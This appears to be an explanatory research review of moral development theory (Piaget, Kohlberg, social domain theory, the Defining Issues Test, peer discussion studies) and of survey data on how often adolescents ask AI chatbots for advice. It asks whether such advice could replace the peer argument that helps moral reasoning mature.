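# Could routine AI moral advice change how adolescents develop moral judgment?

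## What is moral judgment, and what does it mean for it to develop?

Moral judgment is a person's view that an act is right, wrong, fair or owed, whether in one case or in general. Moral reasoning consists of the reasons the person gives for that view and how they weigh them. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how both change with age, and they use the term "moral development" for lasting change in how someone judges, reasons and acts. Definitions of morality vary, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most include concern for other people's welfare, rights and fair treatment. Adolescents (people aged roughly 10 to 19) now take some of their moral questions to assistants, meaning general AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. To tell whether routine advice from assistants could alter moral development, we need to know what develops and how to detect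 a change.

In an invented case, 15-year-old Maya has passed on a secret that a friend told her. The friend has stopped speaking to her, and Maya asks an AI assistant whether she did wrong. She probably already has an answer of her own, and developmental psychologists would be more interested in her reasons for it than in whether it is yes or no.

### From handed-down rules to reasons

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget began this line of research in 1932. He watched children play marbles, asked them where the rules came from, and told them pairs of short stories. In one pair, John opens a door and knocks over fifteen cups he could not have known were behind it, while Henry breaks one cup while sneaking jam. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook chapter, reports that children under 6 typically called John naughtier, and that older children picked Henry. Piaget saw a general shift in such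 answers. Young children treat rules as unchangeable and set by adults, and they judge acts by the damage. By 11 or 12, they understand rules as agreements among equals that the group can change, and they judge by motive and fairness.

At 6, Maya might have said she did wrong because her mother says never to tell secrets. At 15, she is more likely to say that she broke an understanding with her friend, or that they never agreed it was a secret.

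Piaget underestimated young children's moral judgment. When later researchers made the characters' intentions clearer, for instance by acting the stories out on video, preschoolers noticed bad intentions too. Conspicuous damage, such as fifteen broken cups, can distract children from intentions. Piaget's claim about the direction of the change has held up better, since studies in many countries find that children give more weight to motives as they get older.

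The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended the work to adolescents. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes how Kohlberg interviewed 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16 and sorted their reasons into six stages on three levels. At the preconventional level (stages 1 and 2), a child reasons about punishment or personal advantage. At the conventional level (stages 3 and 4), a young person reasons as a member of a family, a circle of friends or a society. At the postconventional level (stages 5 and 6), they ask which rules and rights any good society ought to have. The stage depends on the reason given, so Maya could defend either answer at any stage. The replies below are invented.

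| Stage | What makes an act right | "I did wrong" | "I did nothing wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority, avoiding punishment | "You get into trouble for telling secrets." | "Nobody told me off for it." |
| 2 | Own interests and fair deals | "Now she won't keep mine." | "She told people about me last year, so we're even." |
| 3 | Good motives towards people one is close to | "A real friend wouldn't hurt her like that." | "I only told so that people would be kinder to her." |
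| 4 | Rules that keep a society working | "If nobody kept a confidence, nobody could trust anyone." | "Rules hold a school together, and I broke none." |
| 5 | Rights and principles that people would freely accept | "It was hers to tell. Anyone would want that right, even in a school full of gossip." | "A promise can't bind me to hide what others have a right to know." |

Stage 6, reasoning from universal principles of justice, is missing because Kohlberg stopped scoring it. He found hardly anyone who reasoned that way consistently, and he could not distinguish it from stage 5 using his dilemmas.

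Social domain theory, a rival school, disputes the starting point of this ladder. The psychologist Elliot Turiel began it and developed it with Melanie Killen, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Turiel and Banas claim in *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments* (2020) that children form separate systems of thought for moral matters (welfare, justice, rights), social conventions, and personal matters that are nobody else's business. Researchers tell the systems apart by asking whether an act would be all right if the teacher allowed it, if there were no rule, or if it happened at home instead of at school. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports more than 100 such studies with preschoolers. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if a teacher permits it, "because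 it hurts", but they accept calling the teacher by her first name if she agrees.

If that is right, small children do not simply confuse wrongness with disobedience, and Maya knew long before adolescence that hurting a friend is wrong. Moral development is growth in the ability to handle several kinds of consideration together, a point on which *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* contrasts domain theory with the older stage theories. Maya's question involves all three kinds: the harm to her friend, any custom her group has about what one may repeat, and her own choice of whether she wants this friendship back. According to *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students*, young people widen what they count as personal, such as the choice of friends, between late primary school and the end of high school. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking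 toward Moral Evaluations* found that they also come to see conventions as more open to change than younger children do.

The two schools would therefore look for different signs of progress in Maya. A Kohlbergian would look at whether she reasons from a wider standpoint than she did last year, while a domain theorist would look at whether she can consider the injury to her friend and also give due weight to custom and her own freedom.

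### How researchers measure it

Kohlberg assessed moral judgment through an interview. Its best-known dilemma concerns Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. One drug might save her, but the druggist charges ten times what it cost him to make, and Heinz can raise only half the price. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug, then presses for reasons by asking whether he has a right to it, whether stealing it would violate the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him if he steals it. Scorers use a manual to match the reasons to stages, and other scorers independently score a sample to check that the scores agree.

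This takes a long time, and in the 1970s the psychologist James Rest designed a questionnaire to replace it, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). The respondent reads a dilemma, chooses a course of action, rates twelve considerations for importance and ranks the top four. Most of the considerations belong to one of Kohlberg's stages, but a few are nonsense, included to catch people who do not read the items properly. The usual score, called the P score, measures how much weight a person gives to postconventional considerations. Only these earn points, with four for first place, three for second, two for third and one for fourth.

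Suppose a girl answers the Heinz story with these rankings (the wording is invented):

1. whether a life should come before property, whoever's life it is (postconventional, 4 points);
2. what would become of the law if people broke it when they felt like it (0 points);
3. which rule everyone involved could accept (postconventional, 2 points);
4. whether Heinz would go to prison (0 points).

Multiplying the total of 6 by 10 gives her a score of 60 out of 100 for this story. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) work through the same calculation in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, and give typical scores of about 20 for junior high school students and about 30 for senior high school students. Over the whole test, this ten-point difference averages out to one raw point per story, which a respondent could gain by ranking one principled consideration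 one place higher in each story.

The DIT is a sound test by ordinary standards. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) reports that level of education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in scores in large samples running from junior high pupils to PhDs, and that people's scores rose significantly over a ten-year follow-up. However, the paper loosens the theory behind the test, replacing stages with three schemas, or general patterns of understanding: personal interest, maintaining norms, and postconventional thinking. It describes the main advance of adolescence as the "discovery of society", the realisation that institutions and roles connect people who will never meet.

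Evidence on the order of the stages is less consistent. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements by moral sophistication. The students put them in the order Kohlberg's theory predicts. But in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated an earlier DIT study with 234 people in three age groups and found no clear evidence of a stage order.

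The interview and the questionnaire also measure different abilities, since a person has to produce reasons in the interview but only recognise good ones on the DIT. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) defends the easier task on the ground that people are poor at reporting their own thinking, so an interviewer credits them only with what they can put into words. But in Rest's own early experiments, which Crain describes, adolescents preferred the highest-stage argument they heard whether or not they fully understood it. A teenager who has read many well-made arguments on a screen might therefore rank the right considerations highly and still be unable to build such an argument alone.

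Rest and colleagues distinguish macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and relations among strangers, from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face. They acknowledge that Kohlbergian theories are most useful for macromorality. Maya's trouble with her friend is a matter of micromorality, so a P score may reveal little about how well she thinks it through. Some researchers now write dilemmas closer to students' everyday lives. Ma and Yang (2026), in *From emotion regulation to moral judgment*, gave 500 Chinese students aged 18 and 19 four school situations, among them cheating under exam pressure and an online pile-on against a student who had made a mistake. They tested each student only once, so their results can show differences between students but not development.

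### Twenty years with the same boys

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to see how their moral judgment develops. *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1983) is the classic attempt. Kohlberg's team interviewed 58 boys, who were 10, 13 or 16 at the start, every three or four years for 20 years.

In two earlier longitudinal studies, some teenagers appeared to skip stages and others to slip back, which contradicted the theory. Kohlberg responded by rewriting the scoring system. Changing the scoring after disappointing results invites suspicion, but his team took the reasonable precaution of developing the new manual on seven of the boys and then testing the theory on the other 51. Crain reports that none of the 51 skipped a stage and only about 6 percent showed signs of regression. Four other longitudinal studies from those years gave similar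 results, though two found somewhat more regression, up to 15 percent.

The boys' moral reasoning changed slowly. At 10 they reasoned mostly at stages 1 and 2. By about 14 most reasoned mainly at stage 3, and they continued to do so through their teens while stage 4 reasoning gradually became more common. Stage 4 did not become dominant until their 20s and 30s, and even at 36 only a few had reached stage 5. In the two earlier studies, too, most teenagers either stayed at the same stage or rose by one between interviews three years apart. Moral judgment therefore normally develops very little over a single school year, and a study of an outside influence, good or bad, would have to detect a departure from that slow change.

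The boys' reasoning was less orderly than the word "stage" suggests. Across nine dilemmas, a boy gave answers at his dominant stage only about two-thirds of the time. Rest and colleagues therefore describe development as a shift in how often a person uses each kind of reasoning, whereas Kohlberg described it as a climb from one stage to the next. The sample was also narrow, since all the participants were American boys, and their social class is uncertain. Crain describes the families as middle- and lower-class, while the caption to Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a graph of the same study, describes the boys' socioeconomic background as relatively high.

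### Four objections

The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that Kohlberg's scale was unfair to girls because it was derived from boys. She said boys learn to value justice and rights, while girls learn to value care, responsibility for others and avoiding hurt, which the scale ranks lower. If Maya says only that her friend is in pain and she has to put it right, a scorer would probably record stage 3. A classmate who calls confidentiality a rule that society needs would get stage 4, though it is hard to see why his answer is better here. Gilligan was mistaken about scores. The Macmillan chapter finds little evidence that the sexes differ on Kohlberg's stages, and sex explains less than half a percent of the variation on the DIT. Her claim about what girls value has more support. From adolescence on, females attend somewhat more to care than males do, and the difference is clearest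 when people describe dilemmas from their own lives, which are the kind a teenager would bring to an assistant.

Cultural critics doubt that the stages are universal. Crain notes that researchers rarely find any adult beyond stage 3 in isolated villages and tribal communities. Kohlberg replied that his stages describe ways of reasoning that are compatible with any set of beliefs, and that people in villages where everyone knows each other have little reason to go beyond an ethic of care and good motives. His critics answer that in cultures that value group harmony and respect for elders, a scheme that ranks individual rights highest measures how far people's values are from Western ones. Rest and colleagues concede part of this criticism and treat similarity across cultures as an empirical question.

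Domain theory faces a similar objection. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* gives the example of abortion, which some people consider a private decision and others a moral transgression. A domain theorist could respond that the two groups disagree about whether abortion has a victim, and that both would call it a moral matter if they thought it did. This response keeps the theory's categories, but it means that belief and culture help determine which acts belong in each.

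The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt posed a more radical challenge in 2001, when he argued that moral judgments mostly arrive as quick intuitions and that people find reasons afterwards to defend them. He and his colleagues had told people stories about taboo acts that harmed nobody, and many kept condemning the acts even after they ran out of reasons. Domain theorists reply that people of every age weigh the features of a situation when they judge, and the three-year-olds who excuse using a first name but never hitting do seem to be responding to more than disgust. Haidt did not dismiss reasoning entirely. In his model, one person's arguments can prompt new intuitions in another, so conversation matters even where private reflection does little. His account still makes development hard to measure. If Maya felt at once that she had done nothing wrong, a better argument from her next year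 could mean that she judges better, or only that she defends herself better.

Moral judgment only partly explains conduct. According to the encyclopedia article *Moral Development*, Kohlberg pointed out in the 1960s that experiments on resisting temptation show no clear rise in honesty from the preschool years to adolescence. Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies in 1980 and concluded that moral reasoning and moral action are related overall, but that something else must explain the cases where they differ. In Crain's account, one possible factor is how strongly a person feels the need to act consistently with what they think. Later DIT research fits this pattern. Rest and colleagues cite a review in which 32 of 47 measures of behaviour were significantly linked to DIT scores.

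In *A study on the moral autonomy of adolescents*, Chen and Wang (2026) analysed a national survey of 8,488 Chinese people aged 12 to 20 and reported a gap between moral knowledge and moral action. They relied partly on respondents' reports of their own behaviour, such as never littering or spitting in public, and people tend to overstate how well they behave when answering such questions.

### What advice might change

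Given these disputes, an assistant's advice could change at least four things in someone like Maya, and researchers who study one may learn nothing about the others.

Her views could change. She might come to think that passing on a secret is always wrong, or that it hardly matters. A researcher could easily detect this by asking her before and after, but a new opinion about secrets is not in itself development. Kohlberg would count it as development only if her reasons had changed too.

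Her reasoning could get better or worse while her verdict stayed the same. She might start to notice what the secret had meant to her friend, or stop looking for such things because an answer is always available. Researchers can use the interview and the DIT to study such changes, with the limits described above.

She could also become more or less inclined to judge for herself. Deference means adopting a judgment because of who or what gave it, without being convinced by the reasons. It resembles the respect for adult rules that Piaget saw in small children. Deference is hard to spot from outside. Maya might hold a sensible view and support it with stage 4 reasons, having taken both from the assistant a minute earlier. A scorer would see the kind of reason she gave but could not tell where she got it.

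Finally, there is what she does about it. Maya may conclude that she owes her friend an apology but be too embarrassed to make one. Or she may send one that the assistant wrote. If the apology goes badly, she can take responsibility for the outcome or tell herself that she only did what the assistant suggested.

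## What makes moral reasoning mature in adolescence?

Kohlberg's interviews with the Chicago boys showed that their reasoning changed as they grew up, but not why. Psychologists have proposed three main causes: disagreeing with equals, closely examining the reasons for a view, and being responsible for decisions that affect other people. In ordinary life, these occur together. If Maya argues with a classmate about whether she should have kept her friend's secret, and then has to face the friend, she may experience all three in one lunch break. But an adviser, whether a parent or a chatbot, could easily provide one without the others, so it matters how much each contributes.

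### Disagreement between equals

Piaget thought that children learn to reason about fairness largely from one another. When a child disagrees with an adult, she usually yields to the adult's authority and then has no reason to think further. Children of the same age have no such authority over each other, so each has to justify herself, consider the other's point of view and look for an answer both can accept. Kruger (1992), in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*, traces this argument to Piaget's 1932 book. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, summarise the lesson Piaget drew for teachers, which was that adults do more good by talking with children as equals than by laying down rules, since rules from above reinforce the reasoning that children need to outgrow.

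If Maya's mother tells her she did something wrong, Maya can apologise and go to her room without asking why, but if her classmate Leo tells her the same thing, she will want to know why it concerns him and then why he thinks so.

Kohlberg's school added an explanation of how an argument could change the person who hears it. People approach each new problem with the reasoning they already have. When that reasoning fails, they enter disequilibrium, an unsettled state from which they may recover by building a better way of reasoning. In *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development*, Berkowitz (1980) describes two versions of this idea. In Turiel's version, a person's old reasoning breaks down because of its own flaws. For example, Maya might believe that good people are kind to their friends, then realise that she betrayed one friend by sharing a secret to be kind to another. In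 Rest's version, people understand and prefer better arguments than they can produce themselves, and this gap unsettles them. For example, Leo tells Maya that the secret was her friend's to share, and she sees that this is a better reason than any of her own. If Rest is right, a good argument might help Maya wherever it came from, but if Turiel is right, she has to run into the difficulty herself.

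The first experiments tested whether hearing better arguments was enough to advance young people's moral reasoning. In a single session, researchers presented them with prepared arguments, some one stage above the listener's own reasoning. Berkowitz (1981) points out in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* that the results were poor. In Turiel's 1966 study, the listeners hardly advanced, and they looked better than the control group only because the control group had slipped back. In Keasey's 1973 experiment, the higher-stage arguments gave listeners an advantage after one day but none after two weeks.

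Moral reasoning advanced faster with classroom discussion than it did in the longitudinal studies. Moshe Blatt, a doctoral student of Kohlberg's, led weekly discussions of invented dilemmas with sixth-graders, who are usually 11 or 12. Snarey and Samuelson report that more than a third of them advanced a stage over the year, while few pupils in a control group changed at all.

In the method that Blatt and Kohlberg published in 1975, pupils first gave their own reasons. The leader then picked out an argument one stage above the level of most of the group, explained its strengths and encouraged everyone to reason that way. According to ASCD's *Synthesis of Research in Search of Effective Character Education*, the leader's job was to help pupils reason, not to moralise. The two are hard to separate, because a leader who backs one argument is favouring certain reasons, even if not a particular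 answer.

Educators turned the method into the "plus one" rule: always expose pupils to reasoning one stage above their own. A review by Enright and colleagues found significant gains in 10 of 13 programmes that followed it. The unsuccessful ones tended to be short, some lasting only one to six sessions. But the rule probably doesn't explain why the discussions worked. When Berkowitz examined the published extracts from Blatt's lessons, he found that Blatt pointed out contradictions, exaggerated what pupils had said and raised awkward considerations more often than he made a clear higher-stage argument. Blatt and Kohlberg also found that middle-class children gained almost as much from discussions without a leader.

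Classmates can apparently supply the better arguments themselves. In *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1977), ordinary teachers led the discussions, and pupils advanced substantially in some classrooms but not in others. Progress was more likely in classes that held more discussions and had pupils starting at a wider mix of stages.

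A discussion partner need not be far ahead in moral reasoning, either. Berkowitz, John Gibbs and John Broughton paired undergraduates for five 45-minute discussions and interviewed them before and after. On a scale where 100 points equal one stage of moral reasoning, students in a control group gained about 7 points, those whose partner reasoned at their own level gained 11, and those whose partner was two-thirds of a stage to a full stage ahead gained 13. Only students whose partner was about a third of a stage ahead gained clearly more than the control group, improving by 30-odd points. Berkowitz suggests that such a partner mixes familiar reasoning with new reasoning, which makes the new part easier to absorb.

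Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985), in *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?*, pooled 55 studies of moral education that all used the DIT. Dilemma discussions and broader programmes of psychological development had modest effects, while academic humanities courses had smaller ones. Programmes lasting 3 to 12 weeks worked best. Every age group gained, but adults aged 24 and over gained the most. This counts against the assumption that adolescents' moral reasoning is the easiest to influence, although adults who enrol in such programmes may be unusually willing to change their minds.

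### Working on each other's reasons

Berkowitz first hoped to observe disequilibrium, the unsettled state at the centre of the theory, as it happened. He recorded seven pairs of male students discussing a dilemma and searched the transcripts for confusion, contradiction and inconsistency. These made up only about 4 percent of what the students said and did, and the students' reasoning did not develop significantly. Disequilibrium may not show in speech. He and Gibbs therefore began to look for what people do in conversations that improve their reasoning.

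They concluded that it was transactive discussion, in which each speaker restates, extends or criticises the other's reasoning. A remark counts as a "transact" only if it shows that the speaker has taken in the other person's reasons. "I understand what you mean" does not qualify, because a speaker could say it without having taken them in. Their manual lists 18 types of transact, and the table below applies some of them to an invented conversation between Maya and Leo.

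| Line | Code | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Maya: "I don't think I did wrong. I only told one person." | None | She states a position, but there is no reasoning of Leo's to work on yet. |
| Leo: "Why does it matter that it was only one?" | Justification request | He asks for more of her reasoning without adding to it. |
| Maya: "Because one person can't do her much harm." | Clarification | She explains her own reason to meet his doubt. |
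| Leo: "So it'd be fine if everyone in school told just one person?" | Competitive extension | He stretches her reason to a conclusion that neither of them accepts. |
| Maya: "OK, it isn't the number. It's whether she'd mind that person knowing." | Refinement | She changes her position to deal with his criticism. |
| Leo: "Yeah." | None | He keeps the conversation going but shows no grasp of her reason. |
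| Maya: "Then we both think she should have decided who knew." | Common ground | She combines the two positions into one. |

Maya ends with a better reason than she started with, and Leo never told her what it was.

Berkowitz and Gibbs first compared a pair of students who had developed with a pair who had not. Transacts made up 32 percent of the first pair's conversation and 6 percent of the second's. They later used their scoring manual on 11 pairs, and the scores correctly separated the six that had developed from the five that had not. They had worked out the manual by reading transcripts from the same study, which makes this result less impressive. Students who were about to develop anyway may also have been better at this kind of talk. The codes are also rough. Two scorers agreed on whether a remark was a transact in 93 percent of the cases they could score, but they agreed on its type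 only 53 percent of the time.

Some transacts may help moral development more than others. Early results suggested that restating someone's reasoning predicted little development and that changing or challenging it predicted more, though Walker and Taylor's later study of parents found more support for restating. Berkowitz considered asking "why?" a borderline case of a transact. The question only asks for more of the other person's reasoning, but it can give both speakers something to argue about.

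Kruger used the same idea to test Piaget's claim about equals. She recruited 48 girls from Girl Scout troops in Atlanta and randomly assigned each to talk with a friend or her mother. Each pair discussed two dilemmas about fair sharing until they agreed on the best solution, with no researcher in the room. Each girl also talked through a similar dilemma in a private interview before and after the discussion. The girls' average age was 8.6, so most were too young to be adolescents.

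Both groups started with similar scores. Afterwards, the girls who had talked with a friend averaged 35.3 and those who had talked with their mothers averaged 32.5, on a scale where ten points separate one level of reasoning from the next. The difference is less than a third of a level and is barely statistically significant.

The conversations differed more than the scores did. Girls criticised or developed a friend's idea in about one turn out of eight, but their mother's in only one out of 33. Mothers asked many questions about their daughters' reasoning, and the daughters answered them. Kruger called this pattern Socratic, and it had almost no relation to how well the girls reasoned afterwards. Among the girls who talked with their mothers, those who reasoned best afterwards tended to come from pairs in which mother and daughter had both worked on each other's ideas (a correlation of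 0.60, or 0.44 after allowing for the girls' starting scores). An adult can therefore argue as an equal, though the mothers in this study did so about half as often as the friends.

Kruger defined these styles of conversation after looking at her data, so the correlations are suggestive at best. She also accepted that Socratic dialogue might work better over a longer period than in one short session. An earlier study, *Transactive Discussions With Peers and Adults* (Kruger and Tomasello, 1986), included some older girls. Its participants, aged 7 and 11, also used a higher proportion of transacts with a girl of their own age than with their mothers.

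Reflection could also happen in private, but in the older training studies that Kruger reviews, most of them with adults, people who thought about a dilemma alone changed less than people who discussed it in a group that had to reach agreement. Open-ended discussion, with no need to agree, was also less effective. In another study, pairs who actively debated dilemmas changed more than pairs who listened to arguments.

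Teenagers are not especially good at this sort of debate. In *The Development of Argumentive Discourse Skill*, Felton and Kuhn compared how young adolescents and young adults argued about capital punishment. The adolescents were more preoccupied with keeping up their side of the dialogue and less able to pursue a strategy. Two 13-year-olds may therefore argue at length without addressing each other's reasons. Berkowitz concluded that schools should teach pupils discussion skills as well as giving them dilemmas to discuss.

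### Answering for what one does

When a class discusses a hypothetical case such as the Heinz dilemma, nobody has to live with its decision. Kohlberg gradually came to think that such discussions were too limited. By 1978 he was arguing that educators have to deal with what pupils do as well as how they reason. He also withdrew his objection to teachers who argue openly for particular values, provided that pupils help make and uphold the rules.

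He and his colleagues Clark Power and Ann Higgins studied "just community" schools, which pupils and teachers govern democratically. Pupils there help make the rules, have to persuade others to keep them, and see what happens when someone breaks one. The researchers tracked these rules through a series of phases. First someone proposes a rule, and the group accepts it as an ideal. Then members start to expect one another to keep it. In the final phases they uphold it by persuading offenders and eventually by reporting them. If Maya's school had adopted a rule against passing on private messages, her classmates would have called it a nice idea in an early phase, but by a late phase somebody would have told her to stop.

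The evidence for these schools is thinner than the evidence for classroom discussion. Snarey and Samuelson cite a 1980 review by Higgins, which found that the most effective programmes had pupils discuss real problems in a family or class where everyone had a say. Higgins collaborated with Kohlberg and so had an interest in that conclusion. Power followed pupils at a just community high school for four years, and 22 of 104 showed some stage 4 reasoning at some point. In the study by Colby and colleagues, only 4 of 235 junior and senior high school pupils did. These figures do not show that self-government caused the difference, because Power's pupils had several years in which to reach stage 4 and the two groups may also have differed in age and background.

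Cecilia Wainryb, Holly Recchia and Monisha Pasupathi study responsibility on a smaller scale, by asking children and adolescents to describe times when they hurt someone. They argue that young people come to see themselves as moral agents partly by telling such stories, as they connect what they did with what they wanted and believed at the time and with how it affected the other person. Maya could say that the secret just slipped out, or she could say that she told it because she wanted the others to like her and had not thought about how her friend would feel on Monday. The second account gives her something to do differently next time. These interviews can show how people of different ages make sense of the harm they have done, but they cannot establish that telling the stories makes someone more mature.

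### Does discussion cause the growth?

Blatt's pupils advanced and the control group mostly did not, which is reasonable evidence that something in the programme helped. It is harder to say how far the benefit extends, because most of these studies have people practise on dilemmas and then test them on dilemmas. Kruger went further and used dilemmas about fair sharing for both the discussion and the test. That was sensible, since a brief conversation could hardly affect anything broader, but a pupil might get better at these problems without becoming any wiser in a quarrel with a friend.

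Because the DIT relies on recognising good reasons, the wording of those reasons may also affect scores. In a 1979 study by Moran and Joniak, people preferred lower-stage statements to higher-stage ones when the lower-stage statements had more elaborate wording. A programme that merely accustomed pupils to sophisticated language might therefore raise their scores.

DeHaan and colleagues (1997), whose work Snarey and Samuelson describe, compared four high school classes, measuring moral emotions and behaviour as well as reasoning. Two classes discussed dilemmas, one in an ethics course and the other in a course combining ethics with economics. Students in both improved in their reasoning and behaviour. Students in a third class, where graduate students taught ethics as role models, did not, nor did those in a comparison class. These results are encouraging, but with only four classes, a gifted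 teacher or a cooperative group of students could have produced the same pattern.

A newer review by Brown, McGrath and colleagues (2023) draws on far more people. It combined 214 studies of character education, with more than 300,000 participants in all, and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. This means the average person in a programme did better than about 59 percent of those without one. However, character education covers much more than moral reasoning, and the studies go up only to 2017. In *Moral Dilemma Discussion Revisited*, Georg Lind, who developed his own form of dilemma discussion, reports a much larger effect for the method, a correlation of 0.40, which would equal nearly 0.9 standard deviations. The modest effects that Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma found are a safer guide because they come from a review of many programmes that used a single test.

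A more recent classroom study supports peer discussion, but with older students. In *Vygotskian Business Ethics*, Ohreen, Sundararajan and colleagues (2021) used the DIT and students' journals to compare control groups with business students who discussed ethical cases. They report that discussion improved most students' reasoning, and they call the study exploratory. The closest analyses of how discussion works therefore come from children of about eight and from university students. Discussion plausibly works the same way at 14, but this is an assumption.

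Peers are not always a good influence, either. A group of friends can agree never to tell a teacher about bullying, and can loyally enforce that rule. This would count as a strong norm in the phases that Power, Higgins and Kohlberg described, because the phases measure how firmly a group holds a rule, not whether the rule is good. Kohlberg was aware of this danger and wanted loyalty to the group to go together with loyalty to universal principles of justice. He also wanted individuals to stay independent enough to resist a group that misused its power. In practice, that requires someone, often an adult, who will question what the group takes for granted.

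Kruger notes that children learn planning better with adults than with other children. An adult who knows how to plan an errand can show a child how to do it, and the child loses little by copying. But a child who copies a moral conclusion doesn't learn how to reach the next one. This may be why adults help more with planning and peers help more with moral reasoning, though Kruger left the question open.

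### What to check in a source of advice

The research suggests asking these questions about anyone or anything that gives an adolescent moral advice. The first three have the most support, and the last two rest more on argument than on data.

- Does the young person put her own reasons into words, or does she only hear someone else's? Debating has done more for people's reasoning than listening.
- Does the adviser work on those reasons, by extending them or finding a problem in them? Approval and polite acknowledgement do not count.
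- Does this happen repeatedly? Programmes that ran for several weeks worked better than single sessions of prepared argument.
- Is the adviser's reasoning close enough to her own for her to take it up? A small step ahead seems to be enough.
- Can she criticise the adviser's reasoning and sometimes change the adviser's mind? Kruger's results favour this, but her study was small and the girls were young.
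- Does she have to find an answer that someone who disagrees with her could accept?
- Is the problem real, and does she make the decision and deal with the people it affects?
- Will anyone question the standards that she and her friends already share?

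## How often do adolescents take moral questions to AI, and does it replace talking to people?

In the main surveys of adolescents and AI, researchers have asked whether young people take problems, feelings or relationships to a chatbot, but not whether they ask it what is right or fair. The Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, used one of the most detailed questionnaires for *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026). The closest of the questionnaire's 93 questions is about how often teens get personal advice on relationships, with friends, family and dating as examples. Gallup published a newer survey in November 2026, but the figure that Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* is simply for "advice".

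These categories overlap only partly with moral questions. Plenty of relationship advice, such as how to tell whether someone likes you, has nothing to do with right and wrong. Teenagers also face moral questions that barely involve their relationships, such as whether to report a stranger for cheating in an exam. The survey figures could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many adolescents ask AI for moral advice.

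Some teenagers take problems like Maya's to AI. A 14-year-old French boy told the Lab's researchers that he had asked an AI about a disagreement with a friend, and that it told him "to just talk to him". In a US survey, one young person wrote, "Sometimes we use it for advice on friends or dating or whatever."

### Why the figures range from 12 to 68 percent

The lowest figure comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers. The nonprofit Common Sense Media got a figure three times as high in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 US children and teenagers. Gallup and the cyberbullying researchers Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin reported even higher figures.

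| Survey | Group | What they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | All US teens aged 13 to 17, including non-users | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | US AI users aged 9 to 17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| Hinduja and Patchin | Chatbot users aged 13 to 17 | Advice | 65.6% |
| Gallup, reported by Gault | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Advice | 68% |

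The two lower figures cover different groups, but this does not explain the gap between them. Common Sense Media's 37 percent excludes non-users, which raises it, and includes children aged 9 to 12, which lowers it. Among AI users, 29 percent of those children had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 39 percent at ages 13 to 15 and 48 percent at 16 and 17. Including non-users and dropping the younger children gives roughly 38 percent of all US teens aged 13 to 17, while the comparable Pew figure is 12 percent.

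The wording probably explains more. A girl who asked an assistant about a quarrel might more readily say that she had discussed a personal problem than that she had received "emotional support", which suggests distress. Common Sense Media also asked how often people did this, and 14 of its 37 percentage points come from those who did it less than once a month. Offering that answer may have reminded people of occasions they would otherwise have forgotten. Some of the difference could be growth, since Pew did its survey in September and October 2025 and Common Sense Media in March 2026, but a tripling in six months seems unlikely.

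The two highest figures are for advice, which covers much more than personal problems and could include asking which laptop to buy. Gallup's respondents also included adults up to age 22.

For routine advice, how often adolescents consult AI matters more than whether they have ever done so. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 13 percent of AI users discussed feelings or personal problems with AI at least once a week, including 5 percent who did so daily. The weekly group amounts to about one in nine of all US children and teenagers aged 9 to 17.

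Pew and Common Sense Media both used panels recruited largely by random sampling of US addresses, so their samples should resemble the population fairly well. But both reached teenagers through their parents, and 58 percent of the parents in Pew's survey were not OK with their teen getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Teenagers who know their parents disapprove may be less frank in a survey that came through them.

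Rates also differ by race and ethnicity. In Pew's survey, 21 percent of Black teens had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13 percent of Hispanic and 8 percent of White teens.

### Do they still ask people?

Arguing with other people seems to help moral reasoning mature, so it matters whether AI advice replaces those conversations (displacement) or adds to them (addition). Suppose Maya asks an assistant about the secret and never mentions it to Leo. This is displacement only if she would otherwise have talked to him. If she would have told nobody, no conversation is lost, and the assistant's reply might even lead to one, as it could have for the French boy.

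The most direct evidence comes from the Digital Wellness Lab's report (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,010 teenagers in the United States, 928 in Brazil and 1,076 in France, all chatbot users aged 13 to 17. Among those who had asked a chatbot for personal advice, 27 percent in the US and Brazil asked about relationships often or almost always, compared with 12 percent in France. College and career planning and daily routines were more common topics in all three countries.

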